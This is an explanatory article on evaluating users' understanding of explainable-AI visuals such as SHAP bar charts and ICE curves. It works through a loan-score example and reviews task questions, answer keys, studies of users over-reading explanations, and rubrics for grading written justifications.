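# Measuring whether users understand AI explanation visuals: task questions, graded justifications, and ratings of understandability and trust

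## What is an AI explanation visual, and what would it mean to understand one?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why an AI system produced an output or how the system behaves in general. It exists because most modern models compute outputs from inputs using thousands or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. Much of the field's work produces explanation visuals, which are charts, heatmaps, diagrams or dashboards meant to show a reason to someone such as a loan officer deciding on an application or a doctor looking at a flagged scan.

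The people who design a chart can usually read it. To find out whether anyone else can, researchers ask viewers questions that have right answers, grade their reasons, and collect ratings of how understandable, useful or trustworthy they found the explanation. Researchers must first decide what counts as understanding, which can mean several quite different abilities.

### One applicant's loan score

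Imagine a lender whose model gives each applicant a score out of 100, higher for people it rates as likelier to repay. The average score over past applicants is 50, and that average serves as the baseline. One applicant scores 54. An explanation method divides the 4-point gap among four inputs:

| Input | Contribution | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 50 |
| Income | +18 | 68 |
| Existing debt | −12 | 56 |
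| Recent missed payment | −6 | 50 |
| Time in job | +4 | 54 |

On a bar chart, a vertical line marks zero. The bar for income extends 18 units to the right of the line, and the bar for time in job extends 4. The bars for existing debt and the missed payment extend 12 and 6 units to the left. Each bar shows a feature attribution, the amount by which one input raised or lowered the model's output. The best-known methods for computing attributions are SHAP, which adapts a game-theory rule for sharing a payoff among players, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case.

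This chart is a local explanation, meaning it explains one output, in this case the score for this applicant. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour overall. For example, the lender could average the length of each input's bar over ten thousand applicants and chart the averages. Existing debt might well have the longest bar in that chart, even though income has the longest bar for this applicant. Average lengths ignore sign, so the chart would not show whether debt raises or lowers the score.

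Local and global explanations may produce different kinds of understanding. The manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that they might draw on different cognitive abilities, since knowing why one applicant scored 54 differs from understanding the model as a whole. In practice, local explanations dominate, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 user studies, of which 69 used only local explanations, four used only global explanations and nine used both.

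### Other common visuals

A beeswarm plot shows every applicant's attributions in one picture. Each input gets a row, and each applicant gets a dot in every row. A dot's horizontal position gives the attribution, its colour shows whether the applicant's value for that input was high or low, and dots pile up where many applicants have similar attributions. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, note that a beeswarm encodes importance, direction, magnitude and data density at once. They also cite earlier research in which users misread the size of attributions, confused local with global explanations, or generalised too far from a complicated plot.

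A partial dependence plot is simpler to look at. Its line shows the model's average score as one input, such as income, increases while the other inputs keep their values in the data. A counterfactual display shows a change that would have produced a different result, such as the drop in debt that would have raised this applicant's score from 54 to 60.

For images, the usual visual is a saliency heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the output, such as one patch of a chest X-ray. For language models, some tools draw a graph of the model's reasoning. The nodes stand for intermediate steps (sentences the model wrote, or patterns of activity inside it), and the arrows show which step fed into which.

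Attributions are still the most common type of explanation. Some form of feature importance appeared in 58 of the 82 healthcare studies, and 36 of those used nothing else.

### Four things "understanding" can mean

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of understanding. It uses a proposal from Speith and colleagues, under which a person understands something if and only if they have one or several understanding-related abilities. This definition is useful for writing tests, because a test can check for an ability. But it also means that two people can both "understand" the loan chart and have none of these abilities in common. So it matters which ability a study tests, and for an explanation visual there are at least four candidates.

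The most basic kind of understanding is reading the marks. A viewer who can do this sees that income has the longest bar, that bars to the left lower the score, and that the debt bar is twice as long as the missed-payment bar. The viewer can see all this without knowing what the numbers mean, and might wrongly think that +18 means income made up 18 per cent of the decision, or that the bars start from a score of zero.

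To understand what the explanation asserts, the viewer must also know that this applicant's income raised the model's output by 18 points, measured from an average applicant's score of 50. *In Terms of Explainability* makes the same distinction, between understanding the presentation of information and understanding its content.

Someone can understand a chart's content correctly and still not know how the model behaves. Suppose a researcher asks what this applicant would have scored without the missed payment. One applicant's chart doesn't contain enough information about the model to answer. Removing the bar of −6 would add 6 points and give 60, but the model may subtract more points for a missed payment when debt is high, in which case the debt bar would change too. Even if the inputs acted independently, the score would normally be somewhat above 60, because the baseline averages over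 past applicants, some of whom missed payments, and a clean record would therefore earn a small positive bar of its own.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues treat understanding the explanation and understanding the model as separate properties and warn against using one as a proxy for the other. Their evidence is an interview study by Morais and colleagues on a model for diagnosing cervical cancer. Most of the medical experts found the visual elements easy to interpret and could identify the major and minor influences on a prediction, but the main finding was that the methods did not explain. A single qualitative study can't establish how often this gap occurs, but the missed-payment question shows why we should expect it.

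Knowledge of the model also comes in degrees. In *Explainability in Focus*, a research seminar report, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) compare a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how it works inside and can fix it. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier et al. (2023) make a related distinction between comprehension ("knowing that") and enabledness ("knowing how"). For example, a loan officer may know that debt strongly affects the model's output but not know what to tell an applicant who asks what to do about it.

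In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found that most experiments showed people local justifications and left them to work out how the system operates in general. With the loan chart, people shown only the +18 bar for income could wrongly conclude that income always counts most.

The last ability is knowing what the explanation leaves out. The loan chart shows how the model calculated its score, but not whether 54 is a good estimate of this person's chance of repaying or whether the missed payment was the bank's own error. An officer who has studied many such charts might predict new scores to within a couple of points and still believe that income causes people to repay, which attributions can't confirm or refute.

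The chart may also be wrong about the model. Explanation methods differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. If the true contribution of debt were −3, a participant who read the chart perfectly would form a false belief about the model. Stumpf and colleagues therefore want researchers to check faithfulness, which they call fidelity, before running a user study. They also suggest measuring whether experts who use explanations to improve a model know the limits of those explanations, such as where they would not hold.

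People usually need to understand the explanation before they learn about the model from it, but the four abilities have no fixed order. For example, the engineer who built the loan model could predict its scores from memory and know every limitation of the attribution method, but still misread the colours on a beeswarm plot.

### What a study looks like

In a typical study, participants first give consent, read what the loan model is for, and learn what role to imagine themselves in. A short tutorial then explains the bars and the baseline, often with a practice case. Participants next work through the cases, each of which shows a chart, a task question, and a box for giving a reason for the answer. A task question has a defensible right answer that participants must work out from the visual. Participants then give ratings, mostly on Likert items, which are statements rated on an ordered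 scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The session ends with space for free comments.

Each instrument records something different:

- A task question records whether the participant reached the right answer.
- A stated reason, once graders have scored it against written criteria, records whether the route to the answer was sound.
- A rating of understandability or usefulness records the participant's opinion of the visual, or of their own grasp of it.
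- A rating of trust records an attitude towards relying on the system, and a rating of trustworthiness records a judgement about whether the system deserves it.
- Free comments record whatever the researchers did not think to ask about.

Researchers can measure perceived understanding by asking people to rate how well they understand a visual, and demonstrated understanding by asking them questions that require understanding it. Stumpf and colleagues recommend collecting both, because only comparing the two shows whether people's confidence matches their knowledge.

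Many studies use only part of this plan. Truss and colleagues showed 128 people explanation visuals from seven decision scenarios and measured understanding only through ratings, with no questions that participants could get wrong. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested an explanation module for people who don't program. At least 80 per cent of participants completed each of the five tasks, and everyone then rated their satisfaction and trust. The researchers took the success rates as a sign that the module was usable, which is reasonable, but this concerns operating the software more than understanding the model. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes a more demanding test for a fairness tool, which combines factual questions, predictions of the system's behaviour and explanations in the participant's own words. The researchers built the test themselves because they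 knew of no validated instrument for fairness metrics.

### How common each measure is

Most papers on explainable AI report no test with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which 128, or 0.7 per cent, evaluated an explanation with human participants. That figure is best taken as a minimum, because the search kept only papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and missed studies that described their participants in other words. Suh and colleagues mention an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which included an evaluation with users. The evaluations also vary in quality, and many of the 128 asked participants little more than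 whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no.

The mix of measures in user studies depends on which papers are surveyed. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) classified 97 user studies from leading conferences in AI and human-computer interaction. Of these, 31 measured trust, 25 tested understanding of the model with tasks, and 22 asked people how well they understood it. Only nine both tested understanding and asked about it, so fewer than a tenth of the studies could compare demonstrated with perceived understanding. Eight checked whether people understood the explanation itself.

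Testing seems rarer in healthcare. Of Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' 82 studies, 31 measured trust and 33 measured understanding, but 17 of those 33 relied on self-report alone. Only two used questionnaires to identify participants' mental model, or their picture of how the system works.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) found 126 measurements of the explanation itself across 100 studies, leaving aside trust in the wider system. These included 14 measurements of usefulness, ten of satisfaction, ten of understandability and four of trust. Simulatability, which is how well a user can reproduce the system's reasoning, was measured twice, and one sample item for it was a self-rating: "I believe that I could provide an explanation similar to the agent's explanation."

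Comparing results across studies is even harder, because researchers tend to write their own instruments. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 papers and identified 30 separate qualities that researchers had set out to measure, often under overlapping names. Only 19 of the papers shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the review.

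## What can a task question test?

A researcher could show someone the loan chart and ask how many points existing debt took off the score. Anyone who can read a bar chart would get this right. If the researcher instead asked what the applicant would score with no debt, nobody could answer from the chart. Both questions seem to test understanding, and most researchers write their own, so a score of 80 per cent on an understanding test means little until we know what they asked.

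### Seven questions about one loan

| Type of question | Example | Right answer | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | How many points did existing debt add or take off? | It took off 12 | Reading the marks |
| Comparing features | Which input moved this applicant's score the most? | Income | Reading the marks |
| Combining contributions | (Final score hidden) What score did the model give? | 54 | Understanding what the explanation asserts |
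| Forward simulation | Here are a new applicant's details. What score will the model give? | The model's actual output | Knowing how the model behaves |
| Changing an input | What could this applicant change to reach 60? | Any change that gives at least 60 when the researcher runs the model | Knowing how the model behaves |
| Spotting a model error | On another applicant's chart, a missed payment adds 6 points. Is anything wrong? | Yes, a missed payment shouldn't raise the score | Knowing how the model behaves, and knowing about lending |
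| Recognising a limit | Is income the model's most important input overall? | The chart doesn't show this | Knowing what the explanation leaves out |

Questions about single values and comparisons are easy, but researchers still need them. If someone can't find the −12 for debt, researchers can't tell from their wrong answers to harder questions how well they understand the model. Comparison questions can also catch mistakes with signed numbers. Someone who thinks of −12 as smaller than +4 will say that time in job affected the score more than debt did.

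To work out a hidden score, participants have to know what the bars mean. SHAP attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call this property completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A participant who knows this can compute 50 + 18 − 12 − 6 + 4 = 54. Wrong answers can also show what a participant misunderstood. Someone who thinks the bars start from zero will answer 4, and someone who ignores the signs will answer 90.

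In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a case. They first need to see several applicants' charts, or the whole model if it is small. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) describes variants from an earlier study by Lage and colleagues, who asked people to work out a model's output, check a proposed output, and say how a change in the inputs would alter the output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation to measure understanding while varying how correct the explanations are. The method's weakness is that an experienced loan officer could predict many scores without looking at a chart.

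People can also use different methods to find a change that alters the output. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), some participants who saw the model's weights calculated the change. One needed to lower the total by about 290, divided that by height's factor of 90 to get a little over 3, and decided to reduce height by 4. Others picked the most influential input and kept changing it until they thought the prediction would flip. This shortcut worked even when no explanation was on the screen, so a right answer doesn't show that the participant used the explanation. The division also requires a factor for each unit of height. A SHAP bar shows an input's total contribution for one person, so the same calculation on the loan chart would be meaningless.

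To ask users about model errors, a researcher needs a known fault. A clear example is a chart in which a missed payment adds points. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a subtler one, a model that uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, built explanations for a forecasting model's errors and tested them on users with both objective and subjective questions. A user who misses an error may have misread the chart or may not know what a sensible lending model would do, and a researcher can't tell which from a single question.

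To test whether people recognise a chart's limits, researchers have to offer an answer such as "cannot tell from this explanation". Without it, participants must choose between answers that the chart doesn't support, and they learn from the test that the chart can be used to answer every question.

### Why "would clearing the debt add 12 points?" is a trap

The debt bar is −12, so it seems natural to think that clearing the debt would add 12 points. But, as with the missed payment, the comparison is with past applicants, most of whom owed something. If the model treats each input separately, the bar equals the points the model gives for this applicant's debt minus the points it gives for debt on average. (Both are negative when debt costs points.)

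Very different models can produce the same bar. Suppose the applicant owes £20,000:

| How the model treats debt | Debt bar | Effect of clearing the debt | Effect of cutting it to £8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off 1 point per £1,000; past applicants owed £8,000 on average | −12 | +20 | +12 |
| Takes off 16 points from anyone who owes over £5,000, a quarter of past applicants | −12 | +16 | 0 |
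| Takes off 15 points for debts over £10,000 (12% of past applicants) and 20 points for having no debt on record (6%) | −12 | −5 | +15 |

The model that deducts 1 point per £1,000 of debt takes 20 points from this applicant and 8 from the average applicant, which gives a bar of −12. Clearing the debt would restore all 20 points. The model with a single cut-off at £5,000 deducts 16 points from this applicant and 4 on average, so the bar is again −12, but paying off £12,000 would not change the score. Under the third model, which penalises people with no borrowing record, clearing the debt would lower the score. None of the three gives the applicant 12 points for clearing the debt.

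Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers SHAP and other attribution methods that are complete and "linear", which means that if a model treats its inputs separately, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. If the model could be any of a flexible class, such as neural networks, people who know only the attributions can't reliably do better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. A positive bar doesn't guarantee that increasing the input increases the score, and a bar of zero doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect.

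This is a worst-case result, because people must be right about every model that could have produced the bars. The bars might still be a decent guide to one particular lender's model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived models. Linear models are an exception. Someone who knew that the loan model was linear, that the applicant owed £20,000 and that the average was £8,000 could divide the 12 points by the £12,000 difference, get 1 point per £1,000, and correctly answer 20. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again to see the result.

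In real lending, the inputs with the largest attributions may not be ones an applicant can change to reverse a decision. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, and lenders often take these from the largest attributions. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) shows the explanation for one person whom a model refused credit. The four inputs with the largest SHAP scores included age, which nobody can change, and credit utilisation, where no possible change would have reversed the decision. Only two inputs, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could have reversed it, and neither was among the four. Cheon and colleagues call this "reasons without recourse". They instead compute, for each input, the share of feasible changes that would reverse the decision. Researchers could use the same calculation to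 mark answers to a task question about what an applicant could change.

### Marking answers against the chart or the model

Suppose the attribution method got the loan chart wrong, and the correct contributions were −3 for debt and −15 for the missed payment. The bars still add up to +4, so nothing on the chart looks wrong. A researcher asks which input lowered the score the most. A careful reader answers "existing debt", which matches the chart but not the model. Someone who ignores the chart and follows a hunch that lenders hate missed payments answers "the missed payment", which is correct for the model.

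When a chart misrepresents the model, marking answers against the model penalizes participants who read the chart carefully, while marking against the chart means participants can get full marks for learning something false. Researchers should mark questions about values, comparisons and sums against the chart, to test whether people can read it. For forward simulation and questions about changes, they should run the model and mark against its output, to test whether people can anticipate the model. The two answer keys agree about what the chart shows when the explanation is faithful. When it isn't, researchers who use only one key can't tell whether a chart is confusing or misleading.

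Xuan and colleagues avoided the problem by using only transparent models: a small decision tree and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The explanations came directly from the models' structure, so the researchers could verify that they were correct and attribute mistakes to the participants' interpretation. However, the results may not carry over to the opaque models for which people most need explanations.

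Forward simulation has an advantage here because anyone with access to the model can check what it outputs. It is harder to establish which input mattered most. To compute the effect of income, SHAP estimates what the model would output if the applicant's income were unknown. It can fill the gap with incomes from past applicants in general, or only from those whose other details resemble this applicant's. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that these choices give the same attributions when the inputs are independent of each other and different ones otherwise. They also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods ranked the inputs identically.) So "Which input mattered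 most?" often has no right answer until the researcher names a method and a baseline, whereas "According to this chart, which input mattered most?" can be scored against the chart itself.

### Information given and information left out

The main experiment by Xuan and colleagues tested whether people who can read an explanation also know what is missing from it. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79 per cent of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. The participants read about a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each of them then saw four explanations, in random order and for different diseases:

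- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a "decision surface", which plots how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary
- a counterfactual sentence, which gives the smallest change that would have reversed one person's prediction
- the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with a table of weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false, or impossible to infer. One statement was about information the explanation gave, such as whether glucose was the most important factor. The second was about information it did not give, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For the bar chart, the second statement was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The chart showed how much the model relied on each measurement, but not whether a higher value raised or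 lowered the predicted risk.

Participants were right about the information given 85 per cent of the time for the decision surface, 68 per cent for the bar chart, 53 per cent for the counterfactual and 50 per cent for the model itself. They did much worse on the unspecified information, where the best result was 39 per cent, for the counterfactual. That is not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements each participant saw, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average.

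Participants who did well on statements about the given information scored about the same as everyone else on statements about unspecified information. This is good evidence that the two kinds of question test separate abilities, and that researchers can't infer one ability from the other.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When asked about given information, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. When asked about unspecified information, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who realised they couldn't. This reversal was statistically significant for the bar chart and the full model, but not for the other two explanations.

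Xuan and colleagues conclude that comprehension is a "double-edged sword", because the explanations that people found easiest to read were also the most misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people over-read explanations in general. On statements about unspecified information, people did significantly worse with the bar chart and the decision surface than with the counterfactual, but not significantly worse than with the full model, which was the hardest of the four to read. Each explanation also came with its own statements, so some of the difference may reflect how tempting a particular statement was.

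The answer key is also debatable in places. Participants who saw the decision tree could see the entire model, but the correct response to the statement that "Blood Pressure has the most impact" on this person's prediction was still "cannot infer". This is defensible because a tree doesn't define impact. But participants who traced the person's path through the tree and picked the split that seemed decisive lost the mark just like those who invented information, even though they had made a different mistake.

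### Trying to correct over-reading

In *Explanation Navigator*, three of the same researchers (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) later studied why people read too much into explanations and whether a chatbot could stop them. They used a scenario much like the loan chart, in which a neural network scores applicants for a higher credit-card limit from 0 to 100 and they need 50 for approval.

They began by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. The interviewees looked at explanations of why an applicant called Alex scored 31. One was a SHAP bar chart like the loan chart. Another was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one applicant's score would change as a single input changes and the others stay the same. (A partial dependence plot shows the average of such curves.)

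All nine could rank the bars and say which inputs had lowered the score, but four also used the bars to predict what would happen if an input changed. One reasoned that if an input contributed negatively, its value must be too low and Alex should raise it. This reasoning happens to give sensible advice for an input such as the rate of on-time payments, but on the loan chart it would lead the applicant to take on more debt and miss more payments.

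People made a different mistake with the ICE curves. All nine took the slope or shape of a curve as a sign of how important the input was to Alex's current score. A steep curve shows that the score would change a lot if the input changed, but the input contributed very little to the current score if Alex's value was close to average.

Showing the interviewees all the explanations together didn't reliably help. Many stuck with the display they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already thought. Many misreadings also persisted when a chatbot responded to each question with a more suitable explanation, because it never told people why their original reading was wrong.

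The researchers therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that first tells users when the chart in front of them can't answer their question and why, and then shows them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people. Each person saw either bar charts or ICE curves, under one of three conditions:

- the chart with a short note about its purpose
- the chart and a limited chatbot, which explained what the chart couldn't show but offered no alternative
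- the chart and the full Explanation Navigator.

Participants practised on two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions. The researchers then took the chatbot away and tested everyone on two new applicants. For each applicant there were five questions, and every question had a "cannot tell from this explanation" option:

- Which two factors had the biggest impact on this score?
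- Did the applicant's current value of a named factor contribute positively or negatively?
- If that factor increased and the others stayed the same, would the score be higher or lower?
- What single factor could the applicant change to reach 50?
- Is a named factor the most important one for all applicants? (Or, would increasing it raise other applicants' scores?)

A question that can be answered from one visual can be a trick question when asked about another. The bar chart shows which factors have the biggest impact and whether their contributions are positive or negative. The ICE curves show what happens when a factor changes and how to reach 50. For each visual, only four of the ten questions had an answer.

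| Visual and questions | Chart only | Limited chatbot | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Bar chart, not answerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, not answerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

For answerable questions about the ICE curves, the full Navigator raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points over the chart alone. (The paper also reports overall accuracy, but for the bar chart two of those figures, 49.3 and 76.0 per cent, don't match the weighted averages of the scores above, which come to 44.3 and 71.6. The separate scores are safer to use.)

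People seem to have learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because their scores on the answerable questions rose. If the chatbots had only taught them to tick "cannot tell" more often, they should have ticked it on answerable questions too, and those scores should have fallen.

A bigger problem is that only the chatbot groups had instructions to find out what the chart "can or cannot provide". Those instructions included sample questions very similar to the test questions, such as whether improving the on-time payment rate would increase the score. The chatbot groups also spent longer on the study, about 16 minutes on average compared with 10. Some of their gain over the chart alone may therefore come from practice and from knowing what to look for. This matters less when comparing the two chatbots, since both groups had the same instructions and spent similar amounts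 of time. The full Navigator's lead of 16 points for bar charts and 26 for ICE curves is the best evidence that pointing people to a suitable explanation helps them see the limits of the original one.

The researchers marked these answers against the chart, even though many of the questions had definite answers under the model. A participant who correctly guessed how Alex's score would respond to a change in the number of loans still lost the mark. That is reasonable, because the instructions told people to use only the explanation, but a low score therefore shows that participants read too much into the chart, not necessarily that they held false beliefs about the model.

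The question about all applicants also needs care. Suppose a researcher shows people the loan chart and asks whether debt is the most important factor for every applicant. The correct answer is "no", although "cannot tell" looks right. Income has the longest bar for this applicant, and one exception is enough to disprove the claim. If the researcher asks about income instead, "cannot tell" is correct, because the chart shows only one applicant.

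### Five people and the same answer

A small study of heart-disease predictions also centres on people confusing the explanation of one person's prediction with the model's overall behaviour. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a dashboard with a chat assistant that gave access to the same decision tree and explanation methods. The researchers recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five, mainly because their responses showed signs of improper help from AI. The remaining five used both interfaces and answered six questions on each.

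With both interfaces, all five participants could find a patient's prediction and work out the effect of a hypothetical change. Their answers differed between the interfaces when the researchers asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the chat assistant, four of the five gave resting blood pressure, the top attribution for that patient. With the dashboard and a different patient, all five answered "thal" (thalassaemia status), the most important feature for the model overall. Barbu and colleagues conclude that the dashboard, which shows local and global charts in neighbouring panels, doesn't make clear which chart applies to an individual patient.

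Five people are too few to show where the fault lies, but the readers may not have known the difference between a local and a global explanation. Their success with the chat assistant doesn't rule this out, because the assistant returned the attributions for the patient they asked about. They could copy the top one without knowing that a global ranking existed.

The display is a more likely cause than five separate lapses, because all five participants saw it and gave the same answer. Two of them also wrote comments that suggest they weren't sure what they were looking at. One asked, "Thalassemia? Or average of population?"

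The wording of the questions may have made things worse. "Which feature contributed most to the prediction?" is clear when only one chart is on the screen, but next to a global ranking, someone could take it to be about the model's predictions in general. The researchers matched the two sets of questions, so wording alone can't explain the difference between the interfaces, but an ambiguous phrase does more harm when there are two plausible places to look for the answer.

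It is also possible that all five were right, because Barbu and colleagues don't report which feature had the largest attribution for the dashboard patient, and it may have been thal. One participant answered "thal = 3.0" and added that the average of the population should probably be excluded "as the starting point". This participant seems to have been reading the patient's own chart, where the average would be the baseline, like the 50 on the loan chart. Neither a patient's value nor a starting point would belong in the global ranking.

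The researchers could have avoided this uncertainty by choosing a patient whose strongest feature differed from the model's strongest feature overall. In the loan example, income is strongest for this applicant, but debt may be strongest overall. If a researcher showed people both charts and asked which input moved this applicant's score the most, "income" would suggest that they had used the local chart and "debt" the global one. Asking people which chart they used would help separate those who misread a chart from those who looked at the wrong one.

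## How does grading the justification separate understanding from guessing?

Suppose a researcher shows people the loan chart and asks which input lowered the applicant's score the most. The right answer is existing debt. Someone could choose it by comparing the bars to the left of zero, by assuming that lenders always penalise debt, or by picking one of the four options at random. The researcher can't tell which from the answer alone, but can ask people to explain their choice and grade their explanations.

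### Building the rubric

A rubric is a set of written criteria for giving grades. The simplest useful one for this question has three:

- 0: the answer is wrong
- 1: the answer is right, but the reason is missing or insufficient
- 2: the answer is right and the reason is sufficient.

A response earns a 2 if the answer is correct and the justification is sufficient. Deciding what counts as "sufficient" takes most of the effort, and researchers should do it before they read the responses. They can start by writing down how someone would get the answer from the chart. Here, bars to the left of zero lowered the score, and the debt bar is the longest of those. A sufficient justification has to cover both points but can use any wording, so "the longest bar on the negative side" is enough.

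A grader can also check whether the same reason would lead to the right answer on another applicant's chart. "The longest bar on the negative side" would work for any applicant, but "Debt always hurts loans" would work only when debt had the longest negative bar. Someone who reasons this way might have picked debt even if the chart had shown it raising the score. The belief may be sensible, and even true of this model, but it didn't come from the chart, so the response gets a 1.

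| Answer | Reason | Grade | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | "The longest bar on the negative side" | 2 | Would work on any applicant's chart |
| Existing debt | "It took off 12, the missed payment only 6" | 2 | Compares the two negative values |
| Existing debt | "Its bar goes to the left" | 1 | So does the bar for the missed payment |
| Existing debt | "Debt always hurts loans" | 1 | Comes from prior belief |
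| Existing debt | "It has the longest bar" | 1 | Income has the longest bar |
| Existing debt | Blank, or "just a guess" | 1 | Gives no reason |
| Income | "It has the longest bar" | 0 | Ignores the direction of the bars |

The hardest call is "it has the longest bar" from someone who chose debt. Taken literally, the reason is false. But the question was about what lowered the score, so this person may have looked only at the bars on the left and seen no need to say so. A lenient rubric would give a 2. Either rule is defensible if the researchers write it down and apply it to everyone. Grading a small pilot batch will turn up most of these cases, and the researchers can then add them to the rubric as examples. (Whether two graders would agree on them, and whether people report their real reasons, are separate problems.)

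The wording of the request also affects the justifications people give. If the researcher asks "Why did existing debt lower the score the most?", someone who read the chart correctly may write that people with debts struggle to repay, because the question seems to ask about that. "What on the chart led you to this answer?" is a better prompt, but it hints that the answer should come from the chart, so people should see it only after they have committed to an answer.

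### Good reasoning, wrong answer

None of the three grades fits someone who writes "the longest bar to the left of zero" and then ticks "recent missed payment". This person may have clicked the wrong option or matched the bar to the wrong label, but they still get a 0, the same as someone who ignored the direction of the bars.

Science education researchers call a right answer that comes from wrong reasoning a false positive, and a wrong answer that comes from right reasoning a false negative. *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students' Misconceptions* (Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott, 2015) takes these terms from a physics test by Hestenes and colleagues, who attributed false negatives to carelessness and didn't consider them a problem. Dismissing false negatives is less safe with an explanation visual. If several people describe the right bar but name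 the wrong input, the labels may be hard to match to the bars, which is a fault a researcher wants to find.

The remedy is to grade the answer and the reason separately, ideally without showing the answer to whoever grades the reason. Buzzo and Montecinos (2014), in *Proposal of an enriched three-tier test to assess learning risks in students*, did something close to this with physics undergraduates in Chile. They gave one point for the right answer and up to two for the written justification, so a student with a perfect justification and the wrong answer earned more than one with the right answer and no justification.

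That seems fair in a course, where the teacher wants to reward partial knowledge. In a study of a visual, I would be wary of giving points for the fourth case, because a loan officer who reasons well but names the wrong input still tells the applicant something false. Counting these cases separately would record both the good reasoning and the wrong answer.

### Two-tier tests in science education

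Students can pick the right option for the wrong reason. In 1971 Pinchas Tamir, a researcher in science education, proposed that students should justify their choices in multiple-choice tests. Treagust's *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching* describes how this led to the two-tier test, which he helped develop in the 1980s. The first tier asks a question with two to four possible answers. The second offers a set of reasons, usually four, and a student has to get both tiers right to score.

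In one of Treagust's examples, students aged 14 to 16 mark as true or false the statement that the compound of magnesium and oxygen can be used to line furnaces because it resists heat. They then choose a reason, such as weak forces between molecules or strong ionic forces in the lattice. A student who guesses blindly has a one in two chance of getting the true-or-false answer right, but only a one in eight chance of getting both the answer and the reason right.

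The wrong reasons on offer are ones that students have actually given, in interviews and in written answers to earlier versions of the question. This makes the wrong answers informative. Treagust reports that a 19-question chemistry test of this kind, which 915 students took, identified 18 misconceptions that at least a tenth of them held. A two-tier version of the loan question could offer these reasons:

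- It has the longest bar to the left of zero.
- It has the longest bar on the chart.
- Lenders always penalise debt.

If many people chose income and "the longest bar on the chart", the designer would know that the direction of the bars wasn't clear.

But someone who had no idea how to read the chart could learn how from the first reason in the list, then go back and change their answer. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues report the same worry about science tests, where the listed reasons can contain clues and students may choose whichever reason fits the answer they have already given. Locking the answer before the reasons appear prevents people from changing it, but they can still recognise a good reason that they would never have thought of. Asking people to write their own reason in a text box avoids this, but graders need time to read the responses and many people dislike writing full sentences.

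Requiring both parts to be right is also strict. *Building Thinking Skills in Pre-service Elementary School Teachers* (2011) describes a reasoning test with 24 questions but only 13 points, because most of the questions come in pairs that ask what will happen and why. This scoring removes many lucky guesses, but unlike the three-grade rubric, it doesn't distinguish a student who knew what would happen but couldn't explain it from one who got both parts wrong.

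Buzzo and Montecinos found that far more students chose the right answer than gave what the paper calls the ideal response. One of their questions was close to a chart-reading task. Students on a mechanics course looked at a graph of two bodies' positions over time and had to say when the bodies moved at the same speed, which means comparing slopes. Three quarters of the class chose the right answer, but only 39 per cent gave the ideal response. An ideal response also required the student to be "very certain", so some of that drop has nothing to do with reasoning.

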